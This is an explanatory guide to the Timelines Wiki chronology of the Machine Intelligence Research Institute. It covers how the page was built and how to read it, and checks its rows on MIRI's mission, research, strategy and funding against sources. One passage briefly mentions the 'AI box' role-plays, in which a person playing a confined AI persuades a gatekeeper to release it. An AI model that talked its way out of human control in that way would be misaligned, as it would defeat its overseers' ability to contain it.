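# The Timelines Wiki chronology of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: how to use it and how far to trust it

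## What the timeline is, who made it and how to read it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. MIRI says it now does research and public outreach aimed at keeping artificial superintelligence from causing human extinction.

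Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is a web page that lists about 220 dated events from the institute's history in a table, with footnotes to the sources. The first event is Yudkowsky's birth in 1979, and the last ones date from June 2024. The site has similar chronologies of charities, companies, social movements and fields of research.

### Authors and versions

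Issa Rice hosts Timelines Wiki and wrote the first version of the MIRI page. One online bibliography lists that version as Rice (2017), *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dated June 30. The MIRI entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the same date. The timeline includes a row for its own public release on July 14, 2017.

In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice recommends writing a timeline as a first step towards understanding a confusing topic. The writer can read sources in any order and put each event in its place, and the result stays chronological. He thinks many people skip this step, never learn the basic events, and stay confused. He also uses finished timelines to answer questions, and gives the example of one about the history of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to MIRI. He wrote only a small fraction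 of the wiki's timelines, and thinks another contributor, Sebastian Sanchez, wrote most of them.

Vipul Naik, who also runs a public database of donations, has paid for work on the wiki and reviews its pages. A working list kept by the Timelines Wiki editors shows some of this process, including requests for new timelines, drafts sent back with feedback, and a log of contract work on Naik's own site. Both men have ties to MIRI or its field. Rice calls AI safety his main interest, and a note at the foot of the MIRI page quotes Naik on MIRI-sponsored work he did with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015.

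In 2024 a contributor, Hith, extended the page. Vipul Naik (2024) reviewed the result in *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on September 30 and December 8. The row counts and labels here come from a version dating from around the first review, with footnote retrieval dates up to September 10, 2024. A banner at the top of the page still limits its focused coverage to the period before November 2021, and only 17 rows cover anything after that month.

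That version lacks the changes that Naik requested on September 30. He asked for an expanded overview of MIRI's periods, a summary by year, written criteria for choosing events, and an extra row from December 2022. He also wondered how the page might show MIRI's declining influence in debates on AI safety, if it has declined. In December he listed the yearly summary, the criteria and the question of MIRI's influence as still open. He did not repeat the other two requests, and he found that the periods in the overview now overlapped too much. Hith had therefore probably expanded the overview by then, and perhaps added the missing row. The current page is likely to differ from that version in some of these ways.

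### The page from top to bottom

The page opens with sample questions. Readers can answer three of them from the table: which Singularity Summits MIRI hosted, what MIRI did in its first ten years, and how its stated mission changed. Each comes with instructions, such as scanning the years 2000–2009 or sorting the table and looking at the rows for "Mission". Rice listed two more questions as difficult or impossible to answer from the page. One is when MIRI received its big donations, but that description is partly out of date, since the table now has rows for several large gifts.

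The other question is whether MIRI "has done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017, and adding rows will not settle it. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* explains why. Authors usually add events as they read, follow references and run searches, so events that are easy to find and have definite dates tend to be overrepresented. In the MIRI table, for example, 25 rows record research workshops held between November 2012 and April 2017, and all 25 are based on a single list on MIRI's website. Counting rows per year would make MIRI look busiest in the years this list covers.

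The next part, the "big picture", is a short table that divides MIRI's history into eight periods. Four are defined by who was in charge: Tyler Emerson (2004–2009), Michael Vassar (2009–2012), Muehlhauser (2011–2015) and Nate Soares (from 2015). The other four cover early writings on how to design a superhuman AI (1998–2002), the rise of the modern rationalist community around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong (2006–2009), the years of the Singularity Summits (2006–2012), and the turn from public outreach to mathematical research (from 2013). The table is a reasonable place for a newcomer to start, but its periods overlap, and 2009 falls into four of them.

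The "full timeline" makes up most of the page. It has four columns, for the year, the month and date, the event type and the details. A section of numerical data follows, with a count of Google Scholar results for each year from 2000 to 2020 and charts of Google searches, mentions in books and views of MIRI's Wikipedia article. The Scholar count rises from 6 in 2012 to 29 in 2013 and 138 in 2020, but the search phrase was "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name the organisation adopted only in January 2013. The count misses papers that used the old name, so the low figures before 2013 are a poor guide to how often scholars mentioned the Singularity Institute. The Wikipedia chart avoids this problem by adding up the views under all three of the article's titles.

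The page follows the data with notes on how Rice built it and a list of things still missing. Rice works on his own computer and uploads his changes in bulk, so the wiki's revision history is coarse. A separate log of his edits records the smaller steps. The page ends with 266 footnotes, whose retrieval dates show roughly when somebody worked on a row. Most of the rows on the early years have retrieval dates in June and July 2017, while many of those on 2022–2024 have retrieval dates in September 2024.

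### The rules for a row

Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* calls for each row to describe its event in the present tense and to use "would" for whatever came later. The row on OpenCog, an AI software project that started in 2008 with a grant from MIRI, follows this pattern. Ben Goertzel directs the work, eleven interns join it that summer with funding from Google, and Goertzel "would step down as research director in 2010", so the reader learns of his departure from that role without looking for another row.

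A reader should also be able to understand a row without consulting the cited sources, the other rows or Wikipedia. Authors should identify the people involved, give some background, and explain why the event mattered, including reasons that emerged only later. Many rows on the MIRI page don't meet this standard. Three of them report "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, the "gatekeeper", to let it out. These rows give the date, the gatekeeper's name and the outcome ("The AI is released"), but don't explain the experiment. Most of the workshop rows give only a title and a date.

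Readers can reorder the table, so no row may depend on the rows next to it. A row can refer to another event, but not to "the row above". For example, the row on Yudkowsky's 2017 essays about the "security mindset" names the 2016 talk they grew out of.

Under the rule on balance, authors should avoid relying on an organisation's own publicity. The example given is GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whose website quoted the book *Half the Sky* as advising donors to consult GiveWell. Reviews of the book show that it also suggested a rival, Charity Navigator. This matters for MIRI's timeline because a large share of its footnotes lead to MIRI's own blog, newsletters and news pages. Authors should also supply enough references for a reader to verify each concrete fact, starting with the primary source, and they can add commentary from the time for readers who want more detail.

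Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* explains which events deserve a row. It recommends that editors consider stopping at 300 rows and treat 500 as a soft upper limit, because of what readers can take in and what browsers and the wiki software can handle. MIRI's table still has room for more rows. The timeline should include only those hirings and donations that affected the organisation's course or are significant in some other way. Routine ones belong in specialised databases, Org Watch for staff and the Donations List Website for gifts.

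The wiki's editors welcome small "firsts", even those an organisation would leave out of its own history. The MIRI table has rows for the oldest archived copy of the institute's website (September 14, 2000), the oldest surviving post on its blog (July 10, 2007) and the creation of its first Twitter account (August 13, 2009). Ten rows are about web addresses, including one about singularity.org when it led only to a placeholder page. The editors also want events that show an organisation from outside. One such row is about *Zendegi*, a 2010 novel by Greg Egan with a fictional "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" modelled on the Singularity Institute's plans.

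The timeline has ten rows before the founding in July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* calls such entries "prelude rows" and uses the MIRI page as an example, because Yudkowsky was so central to the founding that his earlier life and ideas help to explain it.

All this guidance is general, and the MIRI page has no inclusion criteria of its own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* has a short list of them, including a rule that the launch of every AI safety organisation gets a row if the authors can find a date. Without such a list, a reader who doesn't find an event in the MIRI table can't tell whether the authors judged it too minor or never came across it. The AI safety page also summarises the highlights of each year from 2013 to 2023, which for now is the best substitute for the yearly summary that the MIRI page lacks.

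### Sorting by event type, and where it fails

The sample question about the Singularity Summits shows the table at its best. The Summits were public conferences on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. To list them, a reader clicks on the heading "Event type", which groups the rows by label, and goes to the rows marked "Conference". There are twelve. Two are annual meetings of the World Transhumanist Association that MIRI sponsored, one covers a set of talks from 2005, and two are academic or professional conferences from 2015. The other seven are the Summits:

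| Summit | Date | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | May 13 | Stanford University |
| 2007 | September 8–9 | San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2008 | October 25 | San Jose |
| 2009 | October 3–4 | New York |
| 2010 | August 14–15 | San Francisco |
| 2011 | October 15–16 | New York |
| 2012 | October 13–14 | San Francisco |

The row for 2012 has no place in it. San Francisco comes from the title of a news article in its footnote.

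The same sort does not show why the list stops in 2012. On December 6 of that year Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit from MIRI, but the row for this announcement is one of 27 in the table with no event type. Others include the change of name in January 2013, arguably the best-known event in the organisation's history, and the publication in July 2016 of a research agenda on machine learning, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". A reader who sorts for "Strategy" will find MIRI's July 2017 announcement that it would do relatively little work on this agenda over the next year, but not the row in which the agenda first appears.

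Labels also vary between rows of the same kind, more often in the later part of the table. A reader who looks under "Staff" for MIRI's leaders would find Emerson, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Soares, but not Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, when Soares became president. The row for that change is the only one labelled "Leadership". The big picture also omits the change, since its last period is Soares's tenure, "2015–present", so a reader who checked the two parts of the page against each other would find that they agree and still miss it.

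MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 is another example. It aimed to persuade the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI, but its row is labelled "Publication", while a strategy update from January 2024 is labelled "Strategy". The departure of MIRI's Agent Foundations team in June 2024, which is as much a staff change as anything else, is the only row labelled "Research".

Sorting is therefore useful for collecting examples but unreliable for proving that something didn't happen. It also helps to read the rows with an empty event type, which sorting groups together, and then to search the whole page for relevant names and words. A search for "Summit", for example, finds the sale to Singularity University and a 2014 row, under "Influence", on the Summits' part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute.

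## Following MIRI's aims and research agenda through the rows

### What the Mission rows record

Four rows are labelled "Mission". Their text comes from the statement of purpose in MIRI's Form 990, the annual return that US nonprofits file with the tax authority. The timeline has a new Mission row wherever the wording of that statement changed.

| Returns for | Purpose given on the return, shortened |
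| --- | --- |
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, support new research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research and a research community, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
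| 2013 onwards | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" by doing research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence |

In 2000 MIRI's only stated purpose was to build an AI. It added support for a wider research community in 2007. In 2010 it put theory into the first clause of its mission statement and added the survival of humanity, worded broadly enough to cover dangers other than AI. Since 2013 the stated purpose has been an outcome that MIRI could in principle achieve without building anything.

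The year on a Mission row is the year the tax return covers, so it doesn't show when MIRI adopted the wording. MIRI signed its return for 2015 in November 2016, according to Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes nonprofits' filings. MIRI was also using wording similar to the 2013 row's before it could have filed a return for that year. When MIRI (2013) announced its new name on January 30, 2013, it gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", and said the mission "remains the same". The 2013 row therefore probably reflects a rewritten form more than a new aim.

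The table has no Mission row after 2013, and it doesn't seem to be missing one. The 2018 return, also on Civic Intelligence, starts with the same text as the 2015 return, down to the misspellings "purose" and "reserach". MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, still has the sentence about a positive impact. (The row's reference to advising "researchers, leasers and laypeople" repeats an error in the return, presumably for "leaders".) But MIRI changed direction in 2017, 2020 and 2023 while that sentence stayed the same. A reader who followed the page's own advice and looked only at the Mission rows to see how MIRI's mission changed would miss all three changes.

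The next rows to try are the six labelled "Strategy", from April 2013, July 2017, November 2018, December 2020, July 2022 and January 2024. They give a usable outline, although the last one is wrong about its main point. Most of the causes and consequences are in rows with other labels or no label.

### From outreach to mathematics, 2012–2013

The first row to read for this turn is May 11, 2012, under "Outside review". It records that Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. The row leaves out his arguments.

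Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI with "Friendly" goals, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody could have tested such a complex theory by experiment. He also thought the institute was neglecting a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, as Google Maps does with routes, whereas an "agent" also carries it out. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He also saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and little effort to get the kind of feedback that would expose mistakes.

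There is only weak evidence that the events in the following rows were MIRI's response to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence, but replied in the comments that comprehensive changes were already under way and had sped up since September 2011. MIRI's research moved towards the theory of Friendly AI, which Karnofsky had argued against. The strategy post of April 2013 doesn't mention him, though one reason it gives does fit his complaint about feedback, which is that outside mathematicians can engage with a clearly stated problem whether or not they share MIRI's worries.

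The row for December 6, 2012 covers the sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University but omits the change of direction that the institute announced the same day. MIRI's fundraising post *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) describes the institute's first 12 years as largely "movement-building" and declares this work done well enough to "Pivot to Research". The institute put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) calls the month's changes the biggest shift in the institute's operations since 2006. The decision was thus public four months before the first Strategy row, and the first research workshop had already taken place in November.

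The new name followed from the sale, because MIRI had agreed with Singularity University to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Researchers had also told MIRI that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The row for January 30, 2013 gives only the old and new names, and the big picture mentions the renaming before the sale, which hides the connection.

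The Strategy row for April 13, 2013 accurately records MIRI's plan to put less effort into outreach and move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, meaning AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. Muehlhauser gave the reasons in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013). He was unsure that more outreach would add much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing it with prestige that MIRI could not match. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy because few people knew enough to contribute. Philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too poorly understood to state precisely. Mathematical problems were easier to hand to outsiders, and Muehlhauser noted that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog.

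Two Staff rows show the plan's effects. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013 because of the Summit sale and changes in MIRI's communications strategy, according to the footnote. An executive assistant left in April because of the move to research.

MIRI renewed the plan a year later, but the table has no row for this. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that he was more confident in the direction than before. He said MIRI would cut its outreach further, leave most of that work to others, and put more into technical research.

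### The research agenda, 2012–2020

The 25 rows on research workshops are more informative when read together, because the titles change. Nine workshops, seven of them held between November 2012 and May 2014, are titled "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" and dealt with how a system can reason about itself. One such problem, which Muehlhauser mentions in the strategy post, is the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI will only rewrite itself if it can prove that the new version is safe. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI has trouble proving that a successor that reasons the same way is safe. The first workshop, which had four participants, led to a logic that uses probabilities to get around a related limit, Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences.

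In 2015 MIRI held six introductory workshops. Three were on logical decision theory, which treats a choice as setting the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Two were on logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. The other was on "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about an agent too intelligent to predict in detail. "Machine Learning" first appears in a workshop title in August 2016, and MIRI held three more workshops with that title by April 2017.

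This fits the unlabelled row for July 27, 2016, on "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The agenda concerned how to make very capable systems do what their operators intend if people build them with methods like those of present-day machine learning. In an earlier agenda, introduced in the EA Forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argued that theoretical work could already make it easier to design safe smarter-than-human systems, and treated getting a machine to learn human values as a vital problem. The earlier agenda has no row, so a reader of the table could take the machine learning agenda for MIRI's first.

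According to the Strategy row for July 2017, MIRI soon cut back its work on the new agenda because Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch was on leave. The row does not suggest that MIRI had judged the problems unimportant. No later row mentions the agenda.

The mathematical work continued alongside it. "Logical Induction", announced on September 12, 2016, is a 130-page paper on logical uncertainty. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices, set so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. "Functional Decision Theory", from October 2017, develops one of the decision theories described above. "Embedded Agency", which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published in instalments in October and November 2018, is about how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.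 The usual models of rational choice leave this out because they put the agent outside its environment, like a player in front of a screen.

By then, though, this was no longer MIRI's main line of work. MIRI writes in its own history that in 2017 its leaders became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and that it began to explore research directions that involved much more engineering. These directions first appear in the row for November 22, 2018, which covers a long update by Nate Soares and other staff. The row gives no details about them because MIRI announced in the same update that it would by default not disclose most of its research.

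That policy affects how far readers can trust the later rows on publications. The research rows for the next few years include Garrabrant's work on "Cartesian frames", a way of modelling agency, in October 2020, and his "finite factored sets", an alternative to the standard mathematics of causation, in May 2021. Both come from the theoretical side of MIRI, and a reader who judged its priorities from its publications would get them roughly backwards.

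The Strategy row for December 21, 2020 correctly records the end of this push but understates the failure, describing slow progress on the directions begun in 2017 and a need to change course. In the update itself, Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He added that MIRI was looking for other plans.

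MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new plan, while continuing some of its research on a smaller scale and writing down its views. The relevant rows are those on the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", a set of discussions with other researchers, and Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" from June 2022. A Strategy row for July 2022 covers a pause in MIRI's newsletter and public communications. The newsletter did not resume until April 2024, but Yudkowsky appeared on a popular podcast in February 2023 and called in *Time* magazine that March for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

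### The January 2024 row and the post behind it

According to the last Strategy row, MIRI's update for 2024 emphasised a shift towards "more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation", along with transparency and collaboration, and invited feedback from the AI safety community. A reader who trusted this would conclude that MIRI had recommitted to research.

Malo Bourgon wrote nearly the opposite in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). He listed three objectives:

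- **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
- **Communications:** explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy aim.
- **Research:** keep funding a range of projects, including technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and research to support the other two objectives.

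Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and elsewhere in the post he called them MIRI's "top focus". MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI researchers was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Bourgon did not expect policy work to succeed either, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

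The row's wording most closely matches a footnote in which Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the decision. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, hire more empirical researchers and develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. Whoever wrote the row may have mistaken her dissent for the policy, or may have guessed from what MIRI used to do. The post contains no request for feedback of the kind the row describes, and ends with a pointer to job listings.

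The row's other source contradicts it just as plainly. Harlan Stewart (2024), in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, described the update as a major shift and gave the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change". The row's date is also wrong. It gives January 14, but a link list under MIRI's announcement of its new leadership dates the update's LessWrong post to January 5, 2024. I would rewrite this row before any other in the table, because readers following MIRI's direction will go straight to it.

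The correction also affects the big picture, where the turn away from outreach has the dates "2013–present". By 2023 MIRI had reversed it.

### What followed, to June 2024

In April 2024 MIRI announced a technical governance team to work on the technical side of regulation. The team then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI planned to expand it to between five and eight people. One of its tasks was to look for weaknesses in "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. A row for May lists comments the team sent to two US government bodies and the United Nations.

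The May 29 row is a fair summary of the communications strategy. In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote that she expected normal political bargaining to reduce any law to an ineffective compromise unless policymakers came to believe that misaligned AI would kill everyone. MIRI would therefore state its view to policymakers, their advisers and the general public without softening it, even if this meant losing some invitations. In the meantime it asked for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and working procedures that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they later chose to. MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, once people knew how to do it safely.

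In the table's last row, the agent foundations team, the group behind "Embedded Agency", departs in June 2024 to work independently. The row should record that MIRI closed the team, because "departs" suggests that the researchers chose to go. MIRI (2024) wrote in its June newsletter that its senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, before they decided on "parting ways". Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, writing as abramdemski (2024), reported that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

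### Since the table ends

MIRI's website is the best starting point for anything after June 2024, and the plans in the last rows are a good guide to what to look for there. Duleba had listed a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference among the projects under consideration. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with accompanying online resources. In the book they argue, as MIRI had since 2023, that building artificial superintelligence under present conditions would lead to human extinction.

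The governance team developed the off-switch into a research programme. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. The team favours the scenario in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development, and then use them for an internationally coordinated halt. In 2025 it also drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI goes further than the off-switch on its current "About" page, where it says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem.

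By September 2026 the newest items on the MIRI updates page included AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis that MIRI's writers and analysts run as an experiment. In the 2024 strategy, Duleba had wanted to start with lasting material, such as books, rather than with quick responses to the news, which is what AI StopWatch offers. The page also had a memo on an internal OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and another that collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international coordination on AI. The second memo is relevant to MIRI's policy aim because a worldwide halt would need China's agreement.

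## Following MIRI's money through the rows

### Where to look for what

Twenty-one rows in the table have the label "Financial". Sixteen of them date from August 2016 to December 2021, so sorting by that label gives a fairly full account of MIRI's finances in those years. The other five come from the 16 years before and cover two fundraising drives, one large gift and a theft discovered in 2009, which has two rows. No row after December 2021 has the label.

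Some of these gaps follow from the wiki's policy of leaving routine gifts to Vipul Naik's Donations List Website. A gift can get a row if the donor published comments with it, according to the wiki's comparison of the two sites, which uses MIRI as an example. That would justify the row for the Long-Term Future Fund's $50,000 grant in April 2019, because the grant investigator explained his view of MIRI in detail. But Loren Merritt, a software developer, has given MIRI $750,000 and has no row. MIRI's timeline has no minimum gift size, so a reader can't infer that a missing gift was small. The wiki's Gates Foundation timeline, by contrast, in 2022 had a threshold of $50 million for a single grant.

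The Donations List Website is a better place to look for a particular gift, because its editors try to list every donation they can find. Rice wrote a guide to it before its planned launch at the end of 2019. The site has a page for each recipient and for each pair of donor and recipient, so a reader can see all the grants MIRI has had from Open Philanthropy, its largest named donor, in one place. Rice also used the site to look for money that reached MIRI indirectly, through organisations that Open Philanthropy funded and the people who worked for them. He warned that the editors updated the site on a somewhat arbitrary schedule and had not yet added many individual donors, so a gift missing from it may still have been made.

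MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on April 30, 2026, lists lifetime totals for donors of $5,000 or more who want recognition. The totals include matching funds that the gifts attracted, but the gifts are not dated. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has a shorter list of donors of at least $500,000, which includes anonymous donors but gives no amounts. The list appears to run from largest to smallest. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is first, and Open Philanthropy is second.

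MIRI's Form 990 returns give its income and spending by year, which none of these sources does. An older copy of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has a return for every year from 2000 to 2022. The 2026 copy adds an auditor's report for each year from 2016 to 2024. MIRI expects to publish the 2025 report in late 2026.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the early challenges

The first Financial row covers a fundraiser that ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000, and MIRI reached the limit. According to the row, Thiel and later his foundation were important funders of MIRI until 2015. MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all, so about $1.5 million of this support has no row of its own. One lead on the rest comes from Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website, which reports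 that Thiel supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. This is a weak source, and a reader who needs the figure should check it against MIRI's 2007 return.

The next drive ran from December 21, 2010 to January 20, 2011. Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, offered to match donations up to $125,000. The row gives the offer but not the result. Both men kept giving, and Evans's lifetime total is now $639,196 and Tallinn's is $1,631,447.

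After that the table has no Financial row until January 2014, when Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, gave MIRI $500,000 worth of its currency, XRP. For comparison, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015.

### Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016–2020

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, when its executive director was Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012.

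The row for that grant quotes Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about MIRI's research without explaining them. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from its theoretical agenda, and sent most of them to its own technical advisers and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work non-trivial but unimpressive. Taken together, it was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

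Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest was the most optimistic. It also wanted more researchers and more varied approaches in a small field, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked time for a long discussion. This prediction makes the reviews weaker evidence against the research.

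One of the five results, then unpublished, was logical induction. It helped MIRI get $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy in October 2017. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives two main reasons for it, and the row includes both. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had by then made enough other grants in the field that a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The row omits that Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance. It had become more confident only that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

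A committee set the amounts of the next two grants, in February 2019 and February 2020, by combining its members' judgments. In both years Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before. The 2020 grant of $7.7 million was the largest MIRI had ever received, but its size is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy thought more highly of the research than before.

### Reconciling the rows with MIRI's total

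The timeline's four rows for these Open Philanthropy grants total $14,066,250. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy in its November 2021 copy and $15,925,143 in its 2026 copy. Most of the gap between the timeline and the 2021 copy has an explanation, but the increase between the two copies has not yet been explained.

| Step | Amount added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
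| Four rows in the timeline | – | $14,066,250 |
| Increase in the 2019 grant | $540,000 | $14,606,250 |
| Retraining grant, 2018 | $150,000 | $14,756,250 |
| Unexplained, to MIRI's 2021 figure | $1,800 | $14,758,050 |
| Unexplained, to MIRI's 2026 figure | $1,167,093 | $15,925,143 |

The row for 2019 still gives the original award of $2,112,500. Open Philanthropy added money in November 2019, bringing the total to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for that year. The rows also omit an Open Philanthropy grant that Good Ventures dates to June 2018. That grant was for MIRI to pay stipends to programmers and other technically skilled people while they spent three to six months moving into AI safety.

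Two grants for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, complicate the sum. The timeline has a separate row for a $32,000 grant to the project in December 2016, and Open Philanthropy later gave it another $100,000 via MIRI. MIRI doesn't seem to have counted either grant in its 2021 figure, because including them would put the total about $130,000 above that figure.

The rise of $1,167,093 since 2021 may have a similar origin. AI Impacts names Open Philanthropy as a supporter and has worked at MIRI, so MIRI may have begun to count grants for the project, but this is only a guess. The EA Forum entry on MIRI still gave a total of "over $14.7 million" for July 2022. If the entry was up to date, this suggests that the extra money came later.

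Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, as is noted in the timeline's row. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for 2020 lists only the foundation's own share, $6,243,750. MIRI must have credited the whole grant to Open Philanthropy, since the sum above works only with the full $7,703,750, so adding Delo's money to MIRI's figure would count it twice.

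### Fundraisers and cryptocurrency, 2015–2021

The timeline has results for MIRI's annual fundraisers in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but no rows for the two before them. On their own, the three results look like a collapse in fundraising. In 2015, Soares led a summer fundraiser that raised $631,957. The 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248, which was $160,000 short of its target.

| Fundraiser | Raised | Donors |
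| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 (summer) | $631,957 | 263 |
| 2016 | $589,248 | 251 |
| 2017 | $2.5 million | over 300 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | over 259 |

The earlier years show that 2017 was unusual and 2019 was a return to normal. The largest gift in 2017, almost a third of the total, was $763,970 in Ethereum from Vitalik Buterin, the currency's co-founder.

In February 2020 MIRI published a list of possible reasons for the fall, which the row for 2019 summarises. Cryptocurrency prices had dropped. MIRI's policy of not disclosing most of its research made the work harder for donors to judge. A change in US tax law encouraged people to save up several years' donations and give them at once. There were fewer matching offers, and some donors thought MIRI needed the money less than before. Some had already given what they could when MIRI's need was urgent, and others had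 left well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves. MIRI also noted that a few big donors accounted for much of the money.

The donor numbers help to sort these reasons. Between 2017 and 2018 the total fell by more than 60%, although the number of donors did not fall much and may have risen. The average gift shrank, which fits the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the dependence on a few big donors. Between 2018 and 2019 the number of donors dropped by about a quarter, and the nondisclosure policy is a more plausible cause of that drop. MIRI had announced the policy only four days before the 2018 fundraiser began.

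The fundraisers also don't account for all of the cryptocurrency money. MIRI's list of donors above $500,000 includes an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2017, but the chronology has no row for this money. The investor's place in the order implies a total between $1.1 million and $1.6 million. That is more than Buterin's gift, the largest in the 2017 fundraiser, so at least part of it probably came at another time.

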